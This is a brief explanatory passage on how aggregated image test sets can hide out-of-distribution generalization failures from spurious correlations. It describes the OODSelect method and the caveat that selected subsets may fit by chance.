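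A mixed test set can also hide the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches standard test sets for images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. Some of the subsets it found made up more than half of a test set, and the images in each subset had recognizable content in common.

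OODSelect searches for this pattern, so some of the subsets it finds could fit by chance. The evidence is strongest when the pattern also holds for models that weren't used to choose the images. In that case, a benchmark that looks misspecified as a whole may still contain a useful test of shortcuts, which researchers could recover by reporting results on those images separately.
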